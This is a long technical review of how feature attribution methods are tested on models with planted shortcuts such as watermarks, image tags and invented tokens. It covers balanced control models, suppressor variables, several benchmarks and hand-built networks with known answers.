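In a 2019 study that researchers still cite as a success for attribution methods, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a model that distinguished horses from cars. The heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one of the two classes, so the model had apparently learned a shortcut. But a watermark has bright pixels and sharp edges, and a method might highlight those in any model, even one that ignores the watermark.

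A control model helps separate these possibilities. It has the same design, and its training images contain the same watermark, but the watermark is equally common in both classes, so it can't help predict the label. If a method highlights the watermark just as strongly in the control model, the highlight is poor evidence of a shortcut. Yang and Kim used a similar idea when they compared object and scene classifiers. Clark, Oliveira, Wilming and Haufe apply it to watermarks in *Feature salience*.

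### Three versions of the same photographs

The researchers took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three datasets from them. They added a light, translucent logo at the top of some images, covering about 12% of the pixels:

| Dataset | Dogs with the watermark | Cats with the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Linked | 80% | 20% |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% |
| Clean | 0% | 0% |

Half of all images have the watermark in both the linked and the balanced data, so it is equally familiar to models trained on either. For each dataset, the researchers trained a small convolutional network 25 times, with five random splits of the data and five random starting points. They then tested every network on all three kinds of data. The table gives the AUROC, another name for AUC:

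| Trained on | Linked test data | Balanced test data | Clean test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Clean | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The linked model's score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the label, so the model used the watermark. It must have used the animals too, because a classifier that used only the watermark would score 0.80 on the linked data.

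The balanced model did equally well on all three test sets, which makes it a good control. The clean model is less suitable because its score fell when the test images contained watermarks. The unfamiliar watermarks evidently affected its output, so an attribution method that highlighted them may have been right to do so.

### The highlight in models that had no use for the watermark

The researchers tested five attribution methods with default settings:

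- integrated gradients
- gradient SHAP, which approximates SHAP values from gradients
- two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ
- deconvolution, an older method that passes only positive signals back

They measured each method's relative importance on the watermark. If $W$ is the set of watermark pixels, $D$ is the number of pixels in the image and $s_i$ is the absolute score of pixel $i$, averaged over the colour channels, this is

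$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} s_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} s_i}.$$

A value of 2 means that watermark pixels score twice as high as the average pixel. Unlike the attribution percentage, this measure accounts for the size of the region.

The researchers ran every model on each test image twice, with and without the watermark. These are the averages for dogs (watermarked cats scored slightly higher):

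| Method | Linked model, no watermark | Linked model, watermark | Balanced model, watermark | Clean model, watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.04 | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.11 | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.11 | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| LRP-ε | 1.15 | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.00 | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 |

All five methods highlighted the watermark in all three models, and most strongly in the model that had never been trained on it. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance ($R^2$), depending on the method. Whether the model was trained on the linked or the balanced data explained only 2% or 3%.

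The second figure somewhat understates the difference the methods found between the two models, because it combines images with and without the watermark, and the models hardly differ on images without it. Adding the watermark raised the relative importance for integrated gradients by 0.69 in the linked model and 0.60 in the balanced model. For LRP-αβ, the increases were 0.93 and 0.65. Across the five methods, roughly 60% to 90% of the increase remained when the watermark had no link to the label.

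All five methods gave the watermark significantly more importance in the linked model, so the scores contain some information about the shortcut. But a developer with only one model can do little with this information. A relative importance of 1.80 looks like strong evidence of a shortcut unless the developer knows that a model without the shortcut would get 1.64. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) calls such misleading highlights false alarms.

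### Edge detectors and inverted colours

The researchers also calculated the relative importance for a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector that compares each pixel with its four neighbours. The filter uses only the image, so its output doesn't depend on any model. It still gave 1.58 for dogs with the watermark and 1.05 for the same dogs without it, close to most of the figures for the balanced model. Using each pixel's brightness as its score gave 1.39 with the watermark.

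To find out whether the methods respond to edges or to pixel values, the researchers inverted the colour encoding, so that 0 stood for the lightest colour and 1 for the darkest. The inverted pictures contain the same information, and models retrained on them were about as accurate as before. But with gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the region's relative importance instead of raising it. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal in the linked and balanced models. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra importance.

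The baseline probably explains much of the reversal. An all-zero baseline is black in the usual encoding and white in the inverted one. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its distance from the baseline, and a light watermark is far from black but close to white. A different baseline might reduce the problem, but the study did not test one.

A second experiment changed the lightness of whole images. The researchers used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and encoded each pixel by hue, lightness and saturation. In the linked data, they darkened half of the animal images and brightened half of the vehicle images. In the balanced data, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. The linked model again relied on the shortcut, and its AUROC fell from 0.97 on linked data to 0.64 on balanced data.

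Four of the methods gave the lightness channel more importance in bright images and less in dark ones, whatever the model had learned. The exception was deconvolution, which gave extra importance to the lightness of altered images only in the linked model, as a good method should, although the effect was small. Whether a method passes the test can therefore depend on the kind of shortcut.

### How a feature unrelated to the label can help

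A balanced watermark can't predict the label on its own, but it may still help a model. If the watermark covers part of a dog, the model may recognise the dog more easily by subtracting what the watermark added. A feature that helps in this way is called a suppressor variable.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, explain the effect with two features. Let $z$ be the label, either +1 or −1, and let $\eta$ be noise unrelated to it. One feature contains both, $x_1 = z + \eta$, and the other contains only the noise, $x_2 = \eta$. If the noise is also +1 or −1, there are four equally likely cases:

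| Label $z$ | Noise $\eta$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A model that uses only $x_1$ is right 75% of the time, because it has to guess when $x_1 = 0$. A model that uses only $x_2$ is right half the time, which is chance. A model that uses both features can be perfect, because $x_1 - x_2$ always equals the label. It gives $x_1$ a weight of 1 and $x_2$ a weight of −1.

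The weight on the suppressor can be larger in magnitude than the weight on the feature that contains the label. More generally, suppose the noise in the two features has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. For every unit of weight on $x_1$, the best linear classifier puts a weight of $-c\,s_1/s_2$ on $x_2$. With $s_1 = 3$, $s_2 = 1$ and $c = 0.8$, this is −2.4, so judging importance by the size of the weights would make $x_2$, which is unrelated to the label, look more than twice as important as $x_1$, which contains it.

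Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example. A doctor measures blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + \text{noise},$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate eaten and $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise. Leaving out the noise, a reading of 125 could come from a diabetic who skipped breakfast or from a healthy patient who ate 100 units of carbohydrate. A good model therefore needs to know about the breakfast, although eating it has nothing to do with having diabetes. Shapley values give a large breakfast a negative score, which someone could misread as a sign that it protects against diabetes.

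### Whether crediting a suppressor is an error

Wilming and colleagues worked out the scores that common methods give in the two-feature problem. The gradient method, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all give the suppressor, $x_2$, a nonzero score. The Pattern method gives $x_2$ a score of zero because it scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ in the table above.

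*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that crediting a suppressor defeats the purpose of an explanation. Haufe and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, since this is what people usually infer from a highlight. For example, a regulator who sees that a hiring model gives weight to sex may conclude that it discriminates, when the model might be using sex to remove the influence of sex from other features. Erasure tests don't catch this mistake, because removing $x_2$ lowers the best possible accuracy from 100% to 75%, and a method therefore scores better for crediting it.

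The opposing argument is that an explanation of a model should describe the model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of Shapley values. One breaks the correlations between features and credits only features that the model uses. The other keeps the correlations and can also credit unused features that are correlated with the ones the model uses.

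The better version depended on the task. For a model of loan defaults, Chen and colleagues replaced each applicant's features with average values, starting with the highest-ranked feature. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked the features with the version that is true to the model. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the version that is true to the data found more of the 40. They think the version that is true to the model is the best choice for most explanations.

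Chen and colleagues' model-based standard implies that $x_2$ deserves credit, because changing $x_2$ alone changes the output, although they did not study suppressors. The other version would not satisfy Haufe and colleagues either, because Wilming and colleagues found that it also credits the suppressor.

The two sides mostly disagree about what a score should mean. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) already distinguishes a feature's influence on the model's decision from its relation to the label, and Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses. Crediting a suppressor is correct under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, but it is a mistake to infer from that credit that the model has learned a shortcut. A balanced control model guards against this mistake by showing how much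 credit the feature gets when it has no link to the label.

Requiring each important feature to be associated with the label also rules out features that are useful only in combination. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes two features that are each independent of the label but together predict it perfectly. For example, the label could depend on whether two coin tosses match. Martin and Haufe agree that looking at one feature at a time is not enough.

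The ordered-pair shortcut that Bastings and colleagues planted works in much the same way, because only the order of the two tokens predicts the label. A method that credited only tokens whose presence is associated with the label would miss the shortcut.

### Shapes on a noisy background

The dispute affects how to interpret *XAI-TRIS*, a benchmark by Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023). They generated images of 64 × 64 pixels, each containing one or two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris. In the simplest task, the model has to tell a T at the top left from an L at the bottom right. Other tasks multiply the shape into the background instead of adding it, or move and rotate the shape.

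The background is independent noise in every pixel, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing creates suppressors, because a pixel beside the shape has nearly the same noise as a pixel under it. A model can use the neighbouring pixel to estimate the noise under the shape and subtract it.

The accuracy figures suggest that the models did this. In the simplest task, logistic regression was 89.7% accurate with independent noise. With smoothed noise it reached 100%, even though Clark and colleagues had made the shape fainter relative to the background.

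One study tested sixteen attribution methods on three types of model and compared them with two edge detectors, random scores and the image itself. The popular methods often did not do significantly better than the random scores or the edge detectors. Explanations could also differ greatly between types of model trained on the same task.

These results are strong evidence against treating a highlighted pixel as associated with the label, but weaker evidence that the methods misdescribe the models. The scoring counts only the shapes' pixels as correct, so it penalizes a method for highlighting a background pixel that the model used to cancel noise. Results with independent noise avoid this problem because the background pixels then contain no information about the noise under the shape.

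One task also shows why importance is hard to define. Each image contains both shapes, each either lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match. Any single pixel is light or dark equally often in both classes, so on its own it has no association with the label. Clark and colleagues still count it as important because their definition also accepts features linked to the label by construction.

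Suppression could also explain part of the highlight in the balanced cat-and-dog model. If a watermark adds 10 to both $x_1$ and $x_2$, the output $x_1 - x_2$ stays the same, but gradient times input adds 10 to the absolute score of each feature. A brighter watermark therefore gets more attribution, even though the model cancels it out.

*Feature salience* rejects suppression as the main cause, because the highlights on the watermark were even stronger for the clean model, which had no opportunity to learn to cancel it. However, the watermark did affect the clean model's accuracy, so the highlights in the two controls may have different causes. The inverted colours are better evidence that visual prominence matters, because the reversal occurred without any change in what the images contained.

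### Raising the shortcut rate step by step

Comparing two models shows whether a score changes at all. Designers can also check whether the score changes by a suitable amount if they use a series of models that rely on the shortcut to different degrees.

*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used such a series to test methods that score whole concepts, such as "smiling", instead of pixels. The paper's own method hides the part of the image that contains the concept and measures how much the predicted probability changes. The paper compared this method with TCAV and three versions of PCBM, which trains a simple model to imitate the original using only named concepts.

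They trained separate classifiers on datasets in which the share of images containing a solid block ranged from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10%. The block was always in the same position and had a different colour for each class. To measure a classifier's reliance on the block, they subtracted its accuracy on images where blocks appeared at the training rate from its accuracy on images without blocks. This gap starts near zero and becomes more negative as reliance grows.

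They did not score the block itself. They averaged the absolute scores of 26 real concepts in photographs of celebrities (the CelebA dataset) and 103 in photographs of everyday scenes (COCO-Stuff). As a classifier comes to rely on the block, it should depend less on the real concepts, so these scores should fall together with the gap. A good method should therefore have a correlation near 1:

| Method | CelebA | COCO-Stuff |
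|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| PCBM (ResNet-18) | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| PCBM (CLIP) | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| PCBM (SigLIP) | 0.66 | −0.63 |

Only Hide and Seek has a strong positive correlation on both datasets. The correlation of −0.84 arose partly because that version's scores rose sharply at a rate of 100%, when the classifier could no longer classify images without blocks.

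A method can pass this test without identifying the shortcut, because none of the scored concepts is the block. The test also favours Hide and Seek, since hiding a concept and recording the change in the output is close to measuring reliance directly. The paper is inconsistent about the number of shortcut rates, mentioning both four and eleven, and about the correlation, which it describes as being with the accuracy gap in one place and with accuracy on unaltered images in another. The reported p-values fit eleven rates.

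Raising the rate this way also makes the block more common, so a change in the scores could partly reflect how often the block appeared in training. Designers could avoid this by keeping the watermark on half of all images and changing only how it is divided between the classes. The balanced and linked cat-and-dog datasets would be two steps in such a series, at 50/50 and 80/20, and further steps could continue to 100/0. Designers should compare the scores with each model's measured reliance on the watermark rather than with the rate, since reliance may not rise evenly. In Yang and Kim's experiment, for example, the dog's effect on accuracy changed in a single step.

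### Methods and models still to test

The cat-and-dog results come from one small type of convolutional network. *Feature salience* did not test LIME, Grad-CAM or the plain gradient. It also did not test larger image networks, transformers, or text or tabular data. *XAI-TRIS* covers more methods, including LIME, but its models are small and it has no planted shortcut with a balanced control.

The share of SHAP's score on the watermark rose as Zhou and colleagues' bird classifiers learned to use the watermark, which is some evidence in SHAP's favour. A network early in training is a kind of control model, and a method that responded only to bright pixels and edges would not show this rise. Comparing fully trained networks would still be useful, because an early network also differs from a finished one in other ways.

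For text, Bastings and colleagues used the model trained on the original data to check accuracy, not to compare attributions. An invented token such as zeroa or onea might get a high score partly because its embedding is unusual. To test this, designers could train another model on texts that contain both tokens equally often under each label, then see whether Grad-L2 still ranks them first.

### A practical set of controls

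For a watermark or a similar planted feature, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. Train a shortcut model and a balanced control on data in which the feature is equally common overall. Repeat this with several data splits and starting points.
2. Test both models on data where the feature predicts the label and on data where it doesn't. Only the shortcut model should lose accuracy.
3. Add the feature to individual test images and record how much each model's logit changes.
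4. Run the attribution method on the same images with and without the feature, and compare the increase in score between the two models.
5. Calculate the same increase for an edge detector and for the raw image.
6. Repeat the comparison with a dark watermark, an inverted colour encoding or another baseline.
7. If the method passes, train models with intermediate links between the feature and the label, and check that the scores rise with measured reliance.

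If adding the watermark changes the shortcut model's logit far more than the control's but raises the attribution score by about the same amount in both, the method is unsuitable for finding shortcuts of that kind. If the control's logit also changes substantially, the control still depends on the watermark, and the designers need a better control before they can judge the method.

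## What a good score does and does not license

A developer who tests an attribution method on a planted shortcut usually wants to use the method on a different model, whose shortcuts nobody planted. A good score supports that use only if the method works the same way on both models.

### Why developers test on shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues argue that the test measures what developers need. In the successes they cite, a heatmap revealed that an accurate medical classifier relied on a doctor's mark or a tag in the image. Someone looking for such errors looks only at the top-ranked features, so a method that ranks the shortcut there is useful even if its lower scores are unreliable. The developer also starts with a hypothesis, for example that the model may base its predictions on a simple combination of words, and the test shows which method is best for checking it.

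Sarpong and Commey endorse the protocol in their 2026 taxonomy because it provides a controlled ground truth for what the model relies on, which human annotations cannot do. They say its main limitation is that the planted task has to match the developer's hypothesis about the real model. They also advise against relying on any single metric, because a method that ranks first on one often ranks last on another.

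The claim is modest. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that highlights don't show how features interact, and that nobody could fully understand a deep network's prediction from highlights alone.

### Different behaviour on altered texts

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) object in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* that a model may behave very differently on texts with a planted correlation than on texts without one. They conclude that the test can show only whether a method detects known correlations.

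On a synthetic text, a BERT model with planted tokens has to classify by zeroa and onea and ignore the praise. On an ordinary review, the same model has to combine words such as "not", "dull" and "charming". The benchmark tests attribution methods only on the synthetic texts, so a method could rank zeroa correctly every time and still be wrong about "not dull". This is a realistic concern because some methods that found single planted tokens did much worse when the rule needed two.

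The test's designers know what the shortcut is, but the attribution method has to identify it from the model and the text alone, without being told what the shortcut is. The test doesn't measure whether a developer would find an input that contains the shortcut, notice the highlight and realise that the highlighted feature shouldn't matter. It also doesn't show whether an unknown shortcut would resemble the planted one.

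Despite their objection, Madsen and colleagues judged this approach the most valid of the existing ones they reviewed. One alternative compares attention weights with the scores from another method, which proves little when nobody knows whether either is faithful. Another changes the attention weights directly and may produce weights that the model would never compute. A third trains a model to have misleading attention weights, but the results concern an unusual model. Fully synthetic tasks have a known answer but can't use real datasets. Madsen and colleagues did not include their own test, Recursive ROAR, in this comparison.

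### Whether a result carries over to another model

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, accept that the planted-shortcut test is valid for models trained on partially synthetic data. But Bastings and colleagues found that the results depend on the model and the task, and Madsen and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion with a different test on eight datasets. If faithfulness varies this much, a good result on one model is weak evidence about another. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar therefore want a test that examines the deployed model and uses only its original data. A planted-shortcut test meets neither condition, because it requires altering the data and training a new model.

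Planting the shortcut in a copy of the real training data, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, makes the test model more like the real one. But even if the two models share a design, their trained weights differ, and the real model's shortcut may be a different kind.

For the same reason, failing the test doesn't prove that a method is unfaithful in general. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar object that the test assumes it does, and the results don't support that assumption, since Grad-L2 did badly on the LSTM and very well on BERT. But a developer choosing a method for BERT doesn't need a general verdict, and can still use the test to compare methods on one model design, one kind of data and one type of shortcut.

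### Artefacts that the user doesn't know about

Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and Kim (2022) studied the problem from the developer's side in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the images.

The study used hand X-rays in five stages of bone development, knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The researchers added one of three artefacts to a single class:

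- a tag with the letters "MGH"
- a pair of vertical stripes
- a blurred background

To check that a network relied on an artefact, they took images that it had not assigned to the artefact's class, added the artefact, and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They called a network a shortcut model if this happened more than 85% of the time, and a normal model if it happened less than 10% of the time for every artefact and class. The check is demanding because the artefact has to override the evidence in the rest of the image. But a shortcut model may still depend partly on that evidence, even though the answer key attributes its prediction entirely to the artefact.

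The researchers tested the gradient method, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They compared maps by structural similarity and treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the averages for hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Artefact | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
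| Shortcut model and answer key | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Shortcut model and answer key | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Normal model and answer key | Tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Both models, images without artefact | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Both models, images without artefact | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

An engineer who already suspects the tag would get reasonable confirmation from any of the four methods. Blur is much harder to confirm, since the maps match the answer key poorly even on blurred images. One possible reason is that gradient-based maps often follow edges, which blurring removes. Even a perfect map could show only that the background mattered, so the engineer would still have to work out that the blur was the reason. The blur figures are not entirely settled, because an appendix table in the longer version of the study lists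 blur values of 0.49 to 0.92 under a label that the text never defines.

The third row of the table shows the false alarms. On images with a tag, the normal model's maps resemble the answer key almost as closely as the shortcut model's do, although the normal model doesn't rely on the tag. For dog photographs and the gradient method, the normal model's maps match the answer key better, scoring 0.76 compared with 0.71 for the shortcut model. Clark and colleagues later found the same problem with watermarks on images of cats and dogs.

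Guided backpropagation has the highest detection score for the tag, but it also produces the strongest false alarms. Sarpong and Commey list it as failing two basic checks, which require a method's maps to change when random numbers replace the network's weights and when the network is trained on shuffled labels. Choosing a method by detection score alone would select one whose maps depend very little on what the model learned.

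The last two rows concern an engineer who sees only images without the artefact. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give this engineer no clear warning. This fits guided backpropagation, whose maps for the two models look much alike. For the other three methods, the similarity is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb, so the maps do differ. These differences may come from the random starting points of training rather than from the shortcut. Comparing pairs of normal models would help settle this.

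### How people rated the models

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible artefacts and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
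|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

In the group that knew nothing about artefacts, no explanation led people to clearly reject the shortcut model. In the other group, only TCAV did. The heatmaps were of some use, since the median rating fell from 4 to 3 with SmoothGrad and stayed at 4 for people who saw only predictions. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a team that got this rating might well release the model.

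TCAV can only test a concept that someone has already named. Adebayo and colleagues also examined ACE, which cuts images into segments and uses them as candidate concepts. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried, and it didn't work for stripes or blur.

Their advice for attribution methods is to run them on inputs that contain the suspected artefact, and to explain the class that the artefact is associated with. This is sensible for confirming a suspicion, but a developer without one may never look at the right input. Suppose that a shortcut occurs in 0.3% of inputs, and the developer inspects 50 at random. The chance that none of them contains it is

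$$0.997^{50} \approx 0.86.$$

The developer would have to inspect about 1,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing the shortcut at least once. Planted-shortcut benchmarks usually omit this search because their designers know which inputs to test.

### Information in the heatmaps that people miss

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute part of this pessimistic conclusion. They argue first that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. In a toy task with hearts and ovals, the ideal heatmaps they constructed scored 1.000 for similarity to the answer key, and heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between two random images, so the values probably depend on details such as how each team scaled its maps, which makes them risky to compare across studies.

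Cardozo and colleagues propose replacing the person with a classifier. For each artefact they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal models on images of simple shapes. A classifier then learned from the heatmaps of 70 models of each kind, and had to tell whether heatmaps from the remaining 60 came from a shortcut model or a normal one. Guessing would score 0.50:

| Artefact | All images | Shortcut's class, artefact absent | Other classes, artefact absent |
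|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.61 |

So the heatmaps contained evidence of a shortcut even for images without the artefact. The evidence was clearest for the class that normally had the artefact, perhaps because a model that relies on a stripe also responds when the stripe is missing. Cardozo and colleagues note that people often can't see these differences.

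The result shows that the information exists, but a developer can't easily use it. The classifier learned from many labelled examples of models with the same artefact. Someone with a single model and an unknown shortcut doesn't have such examples, and natural images are probably harder than simple shapes.

### Shortcuts in medical images

Much of the medical evidence on added artefacts concerns explanations other than feature attribution. In *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023) used simulated and real artefacts in two public collections of medical images. They generated altered versions of an image to expose what the classifier relied on, and proposed a score for how much it depended on the artefact. Their method can help find shortcuts, but it doesn't test whether a heatmap would find them.

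*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a possible shortcut that nobody planted. A model classified chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, and the paper's method ranked the concepts the model used. One of the top concepts was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors. These show that a doctor already suspected an illness. The finding is a good hypothesis, which a developer could test by removing the wires from images and checking whether the prediction changes.

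Wires would also make a harder test for attribution methods than a tag in the corner. They can cross the heart and lungs, so a highlight on a wire could look like a highlight on the anatomy.

### Actors' names and attention heads

Eshuijs and colleagues made their planted shortcut more natural by using actors' names in film reviews, then traced how GPT-2 processed the names. They ran the model on a review twice, once with a shortcut name and once with a neutral name. They then copied the activity of one component at a time from one run into the other to measure which components changed the prediction.

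A few attention heads in the last layers had the largest direct effect. They drew on information about the name that earlier parts of the network had added, especially the first layer, and pushed the output towards one label. To test this account, the researchers measured accuracy on positive reviews under three conditions:

| Condition | Accuracy on positive reviews |
|---|---|
| Neutral name | 83.1% |
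| "Negative" actor | 63.5% |
| Neutral name, with the shortcut components' activity copied from the run with the "negative" actor | 72.1% |

The copied activity reproduced more than half of the drop, so these components are an important part of the shortcut but not all of it. This is more direct evidence of what the model uses than accuracy alone. It also supports treating the name as an important feature, though not the only one.

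With the selected heads switched off, misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points instead of about 30. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove the shortcut, but it also supports Madsen and colleagues' objection. The heads that mattered most for the planted names were barely needed for ordinary reviews, so a method that correctly explains the effect of the names may still be wrong about the rest of the text. The evidence covers only one model and one kind of shortcut, and other heads may have compensated for those switched off.

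Head-based token attribution, the method Eshuijs and colleagues built from these findings, shows how such an error could arise. It did well on planted names, and in reviews without them it found the rating "4/10" better than LIME and integrated gradients did. But it credits the position from which a head draws information, so if the model has combined the meaning of a whole sentence at the final full stop, the method may highlight the full stop. Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge this risk. A benchmark made only of planted names would probably not reveal it.

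### Claims that a score supports

*ExSum* (2022) points out that people who say a model relies on a watermark usually mean that it is likely to do so in any image that contains one. A single heatmap can't establish that, so a developer should check many inputs and confirm the suspicion by changing the feature. The table assumes that the designers have verified that the test model uses the planted feature:

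| Result | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| The method ranks the planted feature first | It can find this type of shortcut in this model design and kind of data | It will find fainter, more complex or unfamiliar shortcuts |
| The feature scores much higher in the shortcut model than in a balanced control | The score responds to reliance on the feature | All the remaining scores are accurate |
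| The method misses a feature that strongly affects the output | It is a poor choice for this type of shortcut in this design | It is unfaithful on every model |
| A method that passed the test highlights a similar feature in a real model | The feature deserves a direct test | The model relies on the feature whenever it appears |
| The same method highlights nothing suspicious in a real model | The inspected inputs show no sign of the tested type of shortcut | The model has no shortcuts |

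## Building the model so that the answer is known

A planted shortcut makes a feature useful for prediction, but the test's designers can't be sure what else the trained model uses. Some researchers avoid this uncertainty by setting a network's weights by hand, or by cutting the connections through which unwanted features could affect the output. Others train the model, then measure how much it depends on each part of the input and use those measurements as the correct answer.

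### A network with hand-set weights

*AttributionLab*, whose two-image example showed a trained network ignoring the central objects, uses networks built without training. Its researchers chose every weight themselves, but kept the usual design of convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. One network, with 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, counts the white pixels in an image and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by 30. The main experiments use a different network, which finds the most common colour in an image.

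The colour network is built from small circuits that each recognise one integer. They use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The first step tests whether an integer $x$ is greater than $i$:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x - i) - \text{ReLU}(x - i - 1)\big).$$

This gives 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting one such test from another picks out a single number $N$:

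$$I_N(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big).$$

A detector for the number 5 works like this:

| $x$ | Greater than 4? | Greater than 5? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A pixel's colour consists of three integers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. To detect the orange (255, 127, 0), the network adds the outputs of three number detectors, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU. The result is 1 if all three numbers match and 0 otherwise. Later layers count the pixels of each colour over the whole image, and each count becomes the logit for that colour.

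The test images have four patches, each a different colour, on a dark grey background (20, 20, 20). About half the pixels inside each patch, chosen at random, have the background colour. The answer key assigns +1 to pixels of the most common patch colour, −1 to pixels of the other three patch colours and 0 to the background.

The researchers justify this answer key with two properties of the network. Sensitivity means that adding or removing any coloured pixel changes the output, and symmetry means that each of these pixels changes it equally. A method should therefore highlight all the coloured pixels evenly. This requirement would not be justified for a trained network, which might recognise a square from its corners alone.

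The symmetry property holds for the pixel counts, but not for the probabilities the network calculates from them. Suppose an image has 12 orange pixels, 10 blue and 5 green, so the probability of "orange" is 88.0%. Removing a blue pixel raises it to 95.2%, while removing a green pixel raises it by only 0.04 percentage points. The answer key gives both pixels −1. In the experiments, integrated gradients explained the probability, so an accurate map would have been less uniform than the key.

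### Colours the network doesn't know

Trained networks can behave arbitrarily on unfamiliar inputs, and *AttributionLab* imitates this. Extra channels switch on at any pixel whose colour is neither the background colour nor one the network counts. These channels feed into the counting layers through random weights, so an unknown colour changes the output unpredictably. Black is an unknown colour even though it looks almost the same as the dark grey background, and many attribution methods use it by default to stand for missing pixels.

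The researchers scored each method by combining its precision, the share of its attribution that falls on the pixels in the answer key, with its recall, the extent to which it covers those pixels. They counted a combined score (F1) of at least 0.5 as a pass:

| Method | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | Black baseline | Fail |
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | Background colour as baseline | Pass |
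| LIME | Felzenszwalb segmentation | Fail |
| LIME | Quickshift segmentation | Pass, but fails at 0.6 |
| LIME | Segment Anything | Pass, also at 0.6 |
| DeepSHAP | Ignoring signs | Pass |
| DeepSHAP | Positive or negative pixels separately | Fail |
| Grad-CAM, IBA, extremal perturbation | Positive pixels only, blurred answer key | Pass |

Most of these results depend on a setting the user must choose. LIME gives every pixel in a segment the same score, so it does well only if the segments follow the patches. Integrated gradients needs the true background colour, which the designers know here but a developer with a trained network usually doesn't.

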